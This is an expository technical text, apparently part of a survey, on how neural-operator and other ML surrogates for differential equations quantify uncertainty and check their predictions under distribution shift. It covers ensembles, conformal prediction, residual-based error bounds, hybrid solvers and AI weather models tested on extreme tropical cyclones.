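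Outside the support of the training data, the uncertainty estimate depends heavily on the starting assumptions. In the rod model with one multiplier per mode, training inputs with modes 1 to 3 do not constrain the multiplier for mode 10. Suppose the members of an ensemble start with values for this multiplier spread evenly between 0 and 1. After training, they fit the data perfectly, but their values still have a standard deviation of 0.29, and the true value (almost zero) is 1.7 standard deviations from their mean. If the starting range is narrowed to between 0.49 and 0.51, the ensemble fits the training data equally well, but the true value is more than 80 standard deviations from the mean.

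### Testing error bars on neural operators under shift

*Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (Mouli, Maddix and colleagues, 2024) tested Bayesian and ensemble methods on FNOs under shift, including the heat-equation models trained on k between 1 and 5. The largest shift there took k to between 7 and 8. Mouli and colleagues compared four sources of error bars:

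- a Bayesian approximation that varies the last layer's weights around one trained solution;
- a network that outputs a variance along with each prediction;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of a network on each run;
- an ensemble of ten networks.

They scored how well the error bars followed the errors. Let eᵢ be the absolute error, σᵢ the predicted standard deviation and τ the 95th percentile of eᵢ/σᵢ. Then

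score = (mean of τσᵢ − mean of eᵢ) / (maximum of eᵢ − mean of eᵢ).

If σᵢ is always proportional to eᵢ, the score is 0. If σᵢ is the same everywhere and the errors are spread evenly from zero to their maximum, the score is 0.9. On the heat equation, the ensemble scored about 0.05 and the other methods about 0.8. For k between 7 and 8, the true solution lay within three standard deviations of the ensemble's mean, whereas the other methods gave wrong predictions with narrow error bars.

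The score doesn't measure whether the error bars are wide enough. τ rescales them, so making every bar ten times narrower would leave the score unchanged.

The ensemble did better because its members had learned different functions. The last layer of each network made their outputs agree on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Methods that vary the weights around a single solution mostly produce near-copies of one function, which agree almost everywhere.

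### A cheaper ensemble and a conservation correction

Ten networks take ten times the computation of one, which uses up part of a surrogate's speed advantage. Mouli and colleagues therefore designed DiverseNO, a single network with several output layers, or heads, that share everything before them. Training minimises

(average relative error over the heads) − λ · (average squared distance between the heads' weights).

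The second term favours heads that differ from one another. Validation error alone would favour λ = 0, so the developers choose the largest λ that keeps the in-distribution error within 10% of the best value. DiverseNO's scores were 2 to 70 times better than those of the three methods without an ensemble, and comparable to the full ensemble's. In a test on flow through a porous medium, its mean squared error was 49% to 80% lower than the ensemble's for a similar amount of computation.

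The variances can also improve the prediction. Suppose the total of a quantity over the grid is known, and the predicted total is too high by an amount d. The correction at grid point i is

corrected uᵢ = uᵢ − d · σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²),

so the least certain points change most. If four points have variances 1, 1, 7 and 1 and the total is too high by 1, the third point falls by 0.7 and each of the others by 0.1.

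Combined with DiverseNO, this correction improved accuracy under shift by up to 34%, but it requires a known total. The total was always zero in the study's heat problem, but the rod in the earlier examples loses heat through its ends, and the amount lost can't be computed without the solution. The correction also increases the error if the variances are large in the wrong places. In the porous-medium problem, it raised the error of the network that outputs its own variance by 1,300% under a small shift. Under large shifts in the two harder problems, errors stayed high whichever method supplied the variances.

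Later work has looked for other ways to avoid training an ensemble. *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations* (Winovich, Daneker and colleagues, 2025) trains an operator to predict its own uncertainty, and reports accurate estimates under shift when the training set is large enough. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad, 2026) leaves the trained operator unchanged and fits a Gaussian process to its errors. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, and here that distance is measured in the operator's internal features. On five problems with varying shapes, the error bars were about as good as an ensemble's at a fraction of the computation, and the method remained robust when the shapes shifted.

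### Errors that all members share

Like the committees used in active learning, an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members make. If every member extends the value at the edge of its training data to inputs beyond it, as decision-tree models commonly do, they will all predict a peak of about 0.085 for the rod at k = 7.5, when the true value is 0.025. *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026) therefore cautions that disagreement between members does not by itself measure how far an input is from the training data.

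In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found this problem in models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. They trained on a random 90% of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They built four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, by resampling the data, using dropout, changing the starting weights, or saving one network at different stages of training. On held-out arrangements, the average spread of the members' predictions was similar to the average error.

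They then compressed and stretched the crystals, by 10% in most tests and 20% in some, and compared the predictions with quantum-mechanical calculations. As the atoms moved away from the training arrangements, the spread rose more slowly than the error. In all four kinds of ensemble, it then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For stretched diamond, the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising, and most of the correct values lay outside the error bars. A newer type of network was also overconfident.

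The cause is unclear. The networks use an activation function that levels off for large inputs, which could make the members' outputs insensitive to further change, but Kurniawan and colleagues found the same levelling-off near the familiar arrangements. Their result is compatible with the success on the heat equation, because values of k up to 8 are not far beyond 5 and the carbon ensembles' spread also grew at first. A large spread is therefore a good reason to doubt a prediction, but a small spread far from the training data is only weak evidence that the prediction is accurate.

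Even without a distribution shift, an ensemble estimates a model's average error better than its error on a particular case. Yen and colleagues trained about 46,000 neural operators with different datasets and starting weights. For each test function, they found the error that 80% of all these models stayed below, then checked how well an ensemble trained on one dataset could estimate it. On one problem, the estimate was off by more than 10% for 65% of test functions with a DeepONet and for 11% with an FNO. Estimates of the average error were usually much steadier. Because the same gaps in the data affect every member of an ensemble trained on a single dataset, Yen and colleagues recommend also accounting for the variation between datasets.

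### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of error bars from errors that the developer has actually observed. For a single number, such as the rod's peak temperature, it works as follows:

1. Set aside some solved cases, called the calibration set, and train the model on the rest.
2. Freeze the model, predict the calibration cases and record the absolute errors. Suppose there are 99.
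3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a target coverage of 90%, take the 90th smallest. With n cases, the rank is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
5. Report every new prediction plus or minus this error.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are ordered from smallest to largest. The true value falls inside the error bar if that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90%. This holds for any model, however inaccurate, though an inaccurate model gets wide error bars.

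A neural operator's error varies across the solution, so *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) trains a second network to estimate the error at each point. For each calibration case, it finds the smallest factor that scales these estimates into a band covering the true solution at 90% of the grid points. It then sorts the factors and chooses one by the same ranking rule. The band for a new case has at least a 90% probability of covering the true solution at 90% or more of the grid points. An ensemble's spread could replace the second network, since the guarantee doesn't depend on where the error estimates come from.

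The extra step matters because raw error bars can be far off. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Ma, Pitt and colleagues (2024) aimed for bands that covered nearly all points in 98% of test cases. The table gives the share of cases in which each method's band covered that many points, and the band's average half-width.

| Method | Darcy flow: success | Darcy flow: half-width | Car surface pressure: success | Car surface pressure: half-width |
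|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 99.5% | 0.00108 | 18.9% | 0.123 |
| Ensemble of ten | 32.2% | 0.00075 | 74.8% | 0.430 |
| Conformal | 98.6% | 0.00062 | 98.2% | 0.551 |

On Darcy flow, the ensemble's bands were wider on average than the conformal ones but still failed in two-thirds of cases, so they must have been too narrow where the prediction errors were large. On the car problem, which had only 500 training cases, the conformal method met the target by using wider bands.

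The 90% guarantee is an average over both possible calibration sets and cases. A particular calibration set may give more or less than 90% coverage. Stent and Boullé show that under mild conditions the actual coverage follows a Beta distribution. Its standard deviation is 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and just under 1 with 999. Coverage can also differ between groups of cases. If nine cases in ten are ordinary and have 95% coverage, overall coverage is still 90% even if the remaining tenth have only 45%.

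### When the calibration cases are no longer representative

The counting argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that any of the 100 could equally well have been the new one. A distribution shift breaks this condition. If a developer calibrates the rod's quadratic curve on k between 1 and 5, the error bar can't exceed 0.018. At k = 7.5 the error is about 0.22, so the coverage there is zero.

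Stent and Boullé saw the same collapse on Darcy flow when only the grid changed. They calibrated uncertainty bands on coarse grids and then ran the operator directly on the finest one. No test case had 90% of its points inside the band, whichever coarse grid they had used. When they instead interpolated the coarse predictions onto the fine grid, coverage was near zero for calibration grids of up to 42 points per side and reached the target at 84.

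A mild shift does limited damage. *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025) applies the bound

coverage under shift ≥ target coverage − d,

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With a target of 90% and d = 0.2, coverage is at least 70%. If the two distributions don't overlap, d is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

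Reweighting can repair some of the damage. As in importance weighting, each calibration error gets the weight p_test(x)/p_train(x). Suppose hard cases make up 20% of the training distribution but 60% of the cases in use, and every hard case has a larger error than any easy case. Each hard case then has a weight of 3 and each easy case a weight of 0.5. A calibration set of 80 easy and 19 hard cases has a total weight of 97, and adding a new hard case brings the total to 100.

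The unweighted rule sets the threshold at the 90th smallest error, which is the 10th smallest of the 19 hard ones. In use, this threshold covers all the easy cases but only half the hard ones, or 70% overall. The weighted rule goes up the sorted list until the weights add up to at least 90. The easy cases contribute 40, so it needs 17 hard cases to reach 90. The 17th smallest hard error covers 85% of new hard cases, and 91% of new cases overall.

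This repair depends on the same conditions as importance weighting. The relation between inputs and outputs has to stay the same, because reweighting old errors can't detect a loss of accuracy on the same inputs. The weights also have to be right, and they are hard to estimate when there are many input variables. The calibration set has to contain cases like the new one, which counts towards the total weight even though its error is unknown. Once the new case's weight exceeds 10% of the total, the known errors can't account for 90%, and the rule returns an infinite error bar, which is appropriate at k = 7.5.

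### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Conformal prediction does not detect when a new case is unlike the calibration set, so a developer needs a separate detector. Detectors typically measure an input's distance from the training data, estimate its probability density under the training distribution, or use disagreement between models.

How well a distance identifies unfamiliar inputs depends on the features the developer uses to measure it. The earlier network had learned to give k = 6 the same feature as k = 2, so in that feature the new case is at distance zero from a training case, even though the prediction is wrong by a factor of seven. Measuring distance in the raw inputs avoids this problem, but it also counts changes that don't affect the answer.

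The density of an input can also be a poor guide to a model's error. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, trained surrogates for fluid flow and found no correlation between their errors and the density of the input. Flows that started from sine waves had the highest density, yet the errors on them were large. An input's density doesn't reflect how hard the equation is to solve from that starting point.

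Their remedy is to estimate the density of the input x and the surrogate's prediction û together:

log p(x, û) = log p(x) + log p(û | x).

The second term is low if the prediction is not a plausible output for that input. To estimate both terms, the method trains a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. It then computes log p(x, û) for a few dozen training cases and flags any new case whose value is more than 1.5 standard deviations below their median. It does not need the correct outputs for the new cases.

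Raonić and colleagues counted an error as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on training cases. By this standard, the detector classified 94.7% of cases correctly on a mixture of fluid flows and 85.5% on the wave equation. The wave test was probably harder because its cases ranged from familiar to very unfamiliar. In another test, a model trained to forecast humidity over South America was used to forecast it over other continents. The detector flagged all the cases from Africa and Asia, where the forecasts were poor, and most from Australia and Oceania, where they were moderately good.

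The link between density and error is derived heuristically and is not guaranteed. The diffusion model also learns what plausible outputs look like from the surrogate's training data, so if both models lack the same physics, a wrong prediction may look plausible. Where the governing equation is known, substituting the prediction into it is a more independent check.

### Declining to answer

A model with a detector or an error bar can abstain from predicting when the uncertainty is too high, which is also called selective prediction. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, points out that good calibration alone doesn't make this work, because the decision to abstain depends on ranking the cases correctly. Multiplying every error bar by the same factor can correct their average width, but it doesn't change which 10% of cases are least certain. Rabanser also shows that someone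 can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service without lowering its accuracy.

The more cases a model declines, the smaller the errors on the rest should be. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, measured this for a model of molecular energies. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal features to predict whether each error would be below 1.64 kcal/mol, and tested it on 3.76 million held-out molecules. A user can accept only the predictions that the classifier rates as reliable with at least a chosen probability:

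| Minimum probability of being reliable | Share of molecules accepted | Average error of those accepted (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| None (accept all) | 100% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 0.7 | About 36% | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | About 16% | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | About 6% | 0.58 |

The shares and the 2.3 follow from the accuracy scores and average errors that Mehdi and colleagues report. Declining the worst 37% of cases halves the average error, and halving it again requires declining about 94%.

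An ensemble of four models was much less useful for this purpose. The rank correlation between the spread of its predictions and the actual error was only 0.229. Using the median spread as the cutoff between reliable and unreliable molecules classified 57.6% of them correctly, slightly worse than the 60% from calling every molecule reliable. The classifier was right for 71.6%.

These molecules were held out of training but not chosen to differ from the training data, and abstention is likely to work less well as that difference grows. In the heat-equation study, the error bars from every method except the ensembles became less informative as k moved further from the training range. With the carbon ensembles, a rule that abstains whenever the spread exceeds a fixed threshold might reject a moderately compressed crystal and accept an extremely compressed one, whose error is larger.

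Abstention also becomes less reliable when unfamiliar cases become more common, even if the detector works as well as before. Suppose a detector declines 90% of unfamiliar cases and 10% of familiar ones. If 1% of all cases are unfamiliar, they make up about 0.1% of the accepted ones. If half of all cases are unfamiliar, they make up 10%. If the detector also weakens and declines only half of the unfamiliar cases, the figure rises to 36%. A developer should therefore measure the share of cases declined and the error on the accepted ones separately for each shifted test, because neither can be reliably predicted from the familiar data used to choose the threshold.

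## Checking predictions against the equations and falling back on a solver

Developers who know the governing equation can test a prediction by substituting it into the equation and computing the residual. This is more direct than measuring an ensemble's disagreement or a distance from the training data. The check does not rely on the training distribution, because the equation holds for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Conventional solvers already use the residual to decide when to stop.

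### From a residual to a limit on the error

Suppose the rod has k = 1, both ends at temperature zero, and a steady supply of heat f(x) along its length. Its final temperature u satisfies

−u″ = f on [0, 1], with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

Let v be a surrogate's prediction that is also zero at both ends. Its residual is r = −v″ − f, which anyone can compute without the true solution. Subtracting the equation for u shows that the error e = v − u satisfies −e″ = r. Multiplying by e and integrating by parts gives

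∫ (e′)² dx = ∫ r e dx ≤ ‖r‖ ‖e‖,

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The error is a sum of sine modes, and the mean squared slope of mode j is π²j² times its mean square. The left-hand side is therefore at least π²‖e‖². Dividing by π²‖e‖ leaves

‖v − u‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / π².

The derivation uses nothing about how the surrogate works, so the limit holds for any network and any input.

Take f = π² sin(πx), for which the true solution is sin(πx). The table gives the limit for three predictions.

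| Prediction | Actual error | Limit from the residual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 sin(πx) | 0.071 | 0.071 | 1 |
| sin(πx) + 0.01 sin(20πx) | 0.0071 | 2.8 | 400 |
| 0.9 sin(πx) + 0.01 sin(20πx) | 0.071 | 2.8 | 40 |

For 0.9 sin(πx), the residual is −0.1π² sin(πx), and dividing its norm by π² gives exactly the norm of the error. For the small ripple in the next row, taking two derivatives multiplies mode 20 by 400π², so dividing by π² gives a limit on the error that is 400 times too large. The rippled prediction has a tenth of the error of 0.9 sin(πx) but 40 times the residual. A small residual therefore guarantees a small error here, but the error can also be small when the residual is large. This matters for neural operators because they often get fine detail wrong.

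A check on a grid can also miss the ripple altogether. If the grid points are 1/20 apart, sin(20πx) is zero at all of them, so the ripple does not affect a residual computed from those values.

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, avoid this gap by computing bounds that also hold between grid points. Their program carries upper and lower bounds on a function and its derivatives through each layer of an FNO, and allows for the largest possible error in every numerical integral. They then convert the bound on the residual into a bound on the error. The table compares that bound with the actual error for one input to each of four trained models.

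| Equation | Actual error | Guaranteed limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.0023 | 0.0080 | 3.4 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0021 | 0.048 | 23 |
| Burgers | 0.0024 | 1.02 | 430 |
| Helmholtz, near resonance | 0.00028 | 5.9 | 21,000 |

The one-dimensional Poisson equation describes the heated rod. The residual contributes 0.0056 to the limit on the error for this equation, and the rest arises because the prediction is not exactly zero at the ends. The limits on the residuals were tight in all four cases, so nearly all the looseness in the error limits comes from converting residuals into errors.

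### Where the limits weaken

The conversion factor, called a stability constant, is 1/π² for the rod, or about 0.1. For the Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = f, the residual in a mode of frequency ω is (ω² − κ²) times the error in that mode. Hsiang and colleagues deliberately set κ² only 0.02 below ω² for one mode, which makes the factor 1/0.02 = 50. The limit has to allow for the whole residual lying in that mode, although very little of it did in their test. At exact resonance, where κ² = ω² for some mode, a prediction can have zero residual and an error of any size.

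When a system changes over time, the limit must also allow for the growth of earlier errors. In the Burgers test, it allows an initial error to grow about a hundredfold by the end. For the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the factor is at least e²⁰, about 500 million, after only 0.8 time units, so the limit is useless. The residual can still show that a prediction is failing. In a 25-step forecast of that equation, it stayed below 10 for eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 as the prediction developed sharp features.

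Discontinuities cause a different problem. Suppose the solution u of Burgers' equation without viscosity is 1 to the left of a jump and 0 to the right. The jump should move right at speed ½. A prediction in which it stands still satisfies the equation everywhere except at the jump, so a check at separate points can pass it. Checking the weak form of the equation, which balances the flow into and out of small regions against the change in the total of u inside them, would reveal the mistake. More flows into a region around the jump than flows out, yet the predicted total there stays constant.

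In some problems nobody knows the stability constant. If the rod's conductivity k(x) varies along its length, the same derivation gives an error of at most ‖r‖ / (k_min π²), where k_min is the lowest conductivity. One thin layer with a conductivity of 0.01 makes this limit a hundred times larger than it would be if k_min were 1. An engineer who doesn't know the layer's conductivity can't calculate the limit.

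*A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (2025) derives lower as well as upper limits on the error, which help show when a large residual means a large error. It leaves nonlinear equations to future work. For those, *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) estimates the error with one Newton correction, which linearises the equation around the prediction and solves the result for the error. The guarantee again needs stability constants from a prior analysis of the equation.

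The same correction can improve the prediction. *Residual-based error correction for neural operator accelerated infinite-dimensional Bayesian inverse problems* (2022) adds it to the neural operator's output, and under suitable conditions the new error is proportional to the square of the old one. The correction takes one linear solve, while a nonlinear solver typically needs several, so it saves time. If the equation is linear, the correction is itself a full solve and saves no time.

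### Learned parts that change only the speed

Developers can also put the network inside a solver instead of checking a finished prediction. On a grid, a linear equation becomes Au = b, where the matrix A represents the equation, u is the unknown solution and b is the source. An iterative solver starts from a guess, computes the residual b − Au, uses it to correct the guess, and repeats until the residual is below a chosen tolerance. A network can replace part of this loop without changing the stopping rule. A bad network makes the loop slower or stops it from finishing, but if the loop does finish, the answer satisfies the equation on the grid to within the tolerance.

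The simplest design uses the network's prediction as the solver's initial guess. Suppose each iteration multiplies the error by 0.95. Reducing the error by a factor of 10¹⁰ then takes 449 iterations from a guess of zero. Starting from a prediction with a 1% error saves 90 of them, or 20%, but doesn't make the rest any faster. For nonlinear equations the guess can matter more. *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods* (Meng, Zhao and Heinlein, 2026) points out that Newton's method can converge very quickly from a good guess and diverge from a poor one. If the equation has several solutions, the guess can also determine which one the solver finds.

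A preconditioner speeds up every iteration. It is a fast approximation to the inverse of A that turns each residual into a better correction. Xiang (2026), in *Neural operator preconditioning from mixed dataset for the Helmholtz equations*, trained a convolutional network for this purpose, with ultrasound treatment through the skull as the application. The solver, flexible GMRES, works as follows:

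1. Give the network the latest search vector, which at the start is the scaled residual.
2. Take the network's output as a new direction in which to change the solution.
3. Multiply that direction by A to find its effect on the residual.
4. Choose the combination of all directions so far that makes the residual smallest.
5. Stop if the residual is below the tolerance. Otherwise, form the next search vector from the part of step 3's result that the earlier vectors don't cover.

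A useless direction wastes an iteration but can't increase the residual, because step 4 can give it a weight of zero. Xiang trained a version of the network on each of six datasets and tested it on new problems of the same kind. It needed an average of 27 to 79 iterations to reach a relative residual of 10⁻¹². GMRES without a preconditioner did not reach that residual within 512 iterations on nearly every problem. The method also converged on scans of real heads, with 64 times as many grid points as in training. Plain GMRES is a weak baseline, though Xiang argues that many conventional preconditioners need too much memory on grids of that size.

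The conjugate gradient method is a standard solver for symmetric problems. *Learning Sparse Approximate Inverse Preconditioners for Conjugate Gradient Solvers on GPUs* (2025) includes conventional preconditioners and a test under distribution shift, in which a measure of the matrices' sparsity doubled.

| Preconditioner | Iterations, familiar | Iterations, shifted | Time, familiar | Time, shifted |
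|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (conventional) | 970 | 1,040 | 166 ms | 207 ms |
| Incomplete Cholesky (conventional) | 385 | 414 | 440 ms | 616 ms |
| Neural IF (learned, earlier) | 354 | 375 | 1,040 ms | 1,222 ms |
| Sparse approximate inverse (learned, new) | 456 | 470 | 132 ms | 168 ms |

The shift raised the iteration counts of the learned preconditioners by 6% and 3%, and those of the conventional ones by 7% and 8%. The shift was evidently mild and made the problems slightly harder for every method. Iteration counts alone can mislead, because Neural IF needed the fewest iterations but took by far the longest. The new method was only about 1.2 times as fast as the simple diagonal preconditioner.

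A neural preconditioner encounters distribution shift even when the user's problem resembles those used in training. Melchers, Dolean and Abdelmalik (2026), in *When can a neural operator replace a coarse solve?*, note that only the first vector the network receives comes from the user's problem. The solver generates the rest, which may look nothing like the training data. Melchers and colleagues therefore also ran tests with random noise as the source term and a much stricter tolerance.

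They compared four related networks as replacements for the part of a conventional preconditioner that corrects large-scale errors. The best network needed as many iterations as an exact calculation on two-dimensional diffusion and advection–diffusion problems, but did worse than the exact calculation on the Helmholtz equation. Two networks that sample their input at fixed points made the conjugate gradient method break down on diffusion, because the method relies on a symmetry they lacked. A user would have got no answer from that solver, which is safer than getting a wrong one.

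### Alternating a neural operator with a classical iteration

Zhang, Kahana and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Iterative Numerical Transferable Solver (HINTS) for PDEs*, exploit the fact that networks and classical iterations tend to be good at opposite things. The Jacobi method, one of the oldest iterations, corrects each grid point using the residual there. It removes fine-scale errors quickly and smooth ones very slowly. A DeepONet handles smooth errors well. HINTS alternates the two:

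1. Start from a guess v, such as zero everywhere.
2. Compute the residual r = b − Av, and stop if it is below the tolerance.
3. On most iterations, apply a Jacobi step to v.
4. On every 25th iteration, say, give the DeepONet the equation's coefficients and r as the source. Add its output to v.
5. Return to step 2.

On a one-dimensional Poisson problem, Jacobi alone still had an error of about 10⁻² after 400 iterations. Using the DeepONet once, for the initial guess, brought this down to about 10⁻⁴. HINTS reached about 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of the computer's arithmetic, in roughly 200 iterations. The DeepONet reduced errors only in the seven smoothest modes. When the error was in finer modes, the DeepONet failed to reduce it and added new errors to the smooth modes, which later cycles had to remove.

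The method converges if a full cycle of Jacobi steps and one network step always shrinks the error. Wu, van Beek and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Learning Based Hybrid PDE Solvers Reliable?*, write this as

‖E(e)‖ ≤ q ‖e‖ for some q < 1,

where E(e) is the error that remains after a cycle that started with error e. With q = 0.1, each cycle adds one correct digit.

A calculation with separate modes shows how this condition can fail. Suppose the network removes 90% of mode 1 but doubles mode 10, and the solver takes 24 damped Jacobi steps between network steps. On a grid with 30 intervals and a standard choice of damping, those 24 steps leave 92% of mode 1 and 0.006% of mode 10. A full cycle therefore multiplies mode 1 by 0.09 and mode 10 by 0.0001, and both vanish quickly. If the grid has 300 intervals but the network and equation stay the same, the 24 steps leave 92% of mode 10. Each cycle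 then multiplies mode 10 by 1.8, and the iteration diverges.

Wu and colleagues found a less obvious failure on a diffusion problem with a fine grid of 801 points. The corrections HINTS made shrank to about 10⁻⁴ while the residual stayed at about 10, which they call a false fixed point. A program that stops when the corrections become small would return a wrong answer, so the stopping rule has to use the residual.

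One cause is that the network is trained on the sources of complete problems, but the residuals it receives later in the loop are mainly what earlier steps couldn't remove. Training the network inside the loop exposes it to these residuals, but in Wu and colleagues' tests this made convergence only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast and training took 6 to 11 times as long. Combining up to about ten recent iterates to minimise the residual worked better. On a Helmholtz problem where a standard acceleration method stalled at about 10⁻², this version reached 10⁻¹⁰.

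Some methods of this type have convergence theorems. *Nodal Hybrid Neural Solvers for Parametric PDE Systems* (2025) proves convergence for a class of symmetric problems that includes diffusion, if the network doesn't amplify fine-scale errors more than the classical steps can offset. Such a condition is hard to verify for a trained network. *Solving Convolution-type Integral Equations using Preconditioned Neural Operators* (2026) proves a similar theorem and states that its conditions on the network would generally be difficult to guarantee all the time. A developer can instead monitor the residual and switch the network off if the residual stops falling.

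An iteration can converge and still give a wrong answer. *Operator Learning with Domain Decomposition for Geometry Generalization in PDE Solving* (2025) divides a complicated shape into pieces and uses a network in place of the exact solver on each piece. The iteration converges, but its fixed point can differ from the true solution. For example, if each round halves the existing error and the network adds up to 0.01, the final error can be as large as 0.02, and more rounds won't reduce it.

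### The cost of a fallback

Another way to combine a surrogate with a solver is to run the surrogate first, check the residual, and call the solver only if the check fails. Dai and colleagues include such a fallback among the things that a test under shift should cover. Let t_s be the time for the surrogate and the check, T the time for the solver, and p the share of cases that fail the check. The mean time per case is

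t_s + pT.

Suppose the surrogate and check together take 0.06 seconds per case and the solver takes 10. If 20% of cases fall back on the solver, the mean time per case is 0.06 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.06 seconds, about five times as fast as the solver alone. Without the fallback, the surrogate would be about 167 times as fast.

| Share of cases that fall back | Mean time | Gain over the solver |
|---|---|---|
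| 1% | 0.16 s | 63 |
| 5% | 0.56 s | 18 |
| 20% | 2.06 s | 4.9 |
| 50% | 5.06 s | 2.0 |
| 100% | 10.06 s | 0.99 |

The gain can never exceed 1/p, so at a fallback rate of 20%, even a surrogate that took no time would give a gain of only 5. The developer should therefore work on the failure rate instead of the network's speed. Starting the solver from the rejected prediction also helps. If this saves 20% of the solver's time, as in the earlier example, the mean time falls to 1.66 seconds.

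Under distribution shift, more cases fail the check and go to the solver, so the system slows down but stays accurate if the check is sound. This works well for a design study that runs overnight, but not for a controller that needs every answer within a second, because the slowest cases still take 10.06 seconds.

The figure of 0.06 seconds assumes that the residual can be computed quickly on a grid. Computing the guaranteed limits of Hsiang and colleagues took between 29 seconds and 9 minutes per input on a data-centre GPU. With a 10-second solver, skipping the surrogate and solving every case would be faster than computing these limits.

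The developer also has to choose the residual at which a prediction fails. The theoretical limit is safe, but it may reject many good predictions. If the maximum allowed error is 0.1, it would reject the rippled prediction for the rod, whose error is only 0.007. A threshold set from solved cases can be looser, but it depends on the distribution of those cases, so it loses the main advantage of checking against the equation. If the errors in those cases are mostly ripples like this one, a residual norm of 28 looks harmless, but the same residual in mode 1 means an error of 2.8, nearly three times the rod's true peak temperature.

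### What a small residual cannot show

Jakeman and colleagues distinguish verification, checking whether a model solves its equations correctly, from validation, checking whether they are the correct equations for the purpose. Computing a residual is only verification. If the equation leaves out a process, such as heat loss through the rod's sides, a wrong prediction can have zero residual, and a solver for the same equation would give the same wrong answer. The same applies to wrong inputs, because the program computes the residual from whatever source and conductivity the user supplies. Detecting either mistake requires measurements of the rod.

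The check also needs a prediction complete enough to substitute into the equation. For a system that changes over time, this includes the rate of change, which a prediction of the final state alone doesn't supply.

Models that forecast from observations often have no equation to check their predictions against. For this reason, Hsiang and colleagues rule out residual checks for purely data-driven weather forecasting. But they applied their method to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters and showed that its forecast for one afternoon in July 2023 did not exceed 47.24 °C anywhere in a region covering California. The calculation took 3.6 hours. This limit applies only to the model's output, so the actual temperature could have been higher.

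Predictions of molecular properties are often just as hard to check. A model may predict only a molecule's energy, but the quantum-mechanical equation that determines the energy involves the state of all the electrons, so the residual can't be computed from the prediction alone. A chemist can fall back on a full quantum-mechanical calculation, but must decide when to do so without that check. For a property such as toxicity, there is no equation to solve and the fallback is an experiment.

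## Judging the evidence in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but most AI weather models predict from past data alone, so users can't check their forecasts with a residual. Researchers instead compare the forecasts with past weather left out of the training data. In 2025 and 2026, this evidence led to apparently opposite conclusions about extreme events. In one large comparison, a physics-based model beat AI models on record heat, and in another it lost to them.

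### Physical and AI forecasts

A physics-based forecast begins with data assimilation, which combines recent observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. A solver then steps the equations forward from that state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces a single high-resolution forecast, HRES, in this way. It also runs the IFS ensemble, 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The ERA5 reanalysis applies one version of data assimilation to past observations, so it has some of the physical model's errors, particularly in rainfall and in the peak winds of cyclones.

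AI weather models learn from ERA5 to predict the weather 6 or 12 hours ahead, and make longer forecasts by feeding their output back in as input. Deterministic models, such as FourCastNet, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, give one forecast for each starting state. Probabilistic models, such as GenCast and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2), generate an ensemble of forecasts.

### Retraining without the strongest cyclones

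The most direct test of extrapolation is to remove the extremes from the training data and retrain the model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record doesn't contain it.

Forecasters rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers took the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and removed every global snapshot in which the pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This excluded nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. They also made three other reduced training sets for comparison. They trained each version of the model five times from different random starting values, and tested it on the 20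 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though consistently too weak |
| A random quarter of the snapshots, none with a strong storm | About as good as with all the data |
| Category 3–5 storms everywhere | Typical pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms in the western Pacific only, or in the North Atlantic only | Every storm in that basin intensifies, many to well below 970 hPa |

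The second row shows that having less data did not cause the failure in the third. The third version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the tracks of the strongest storms, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

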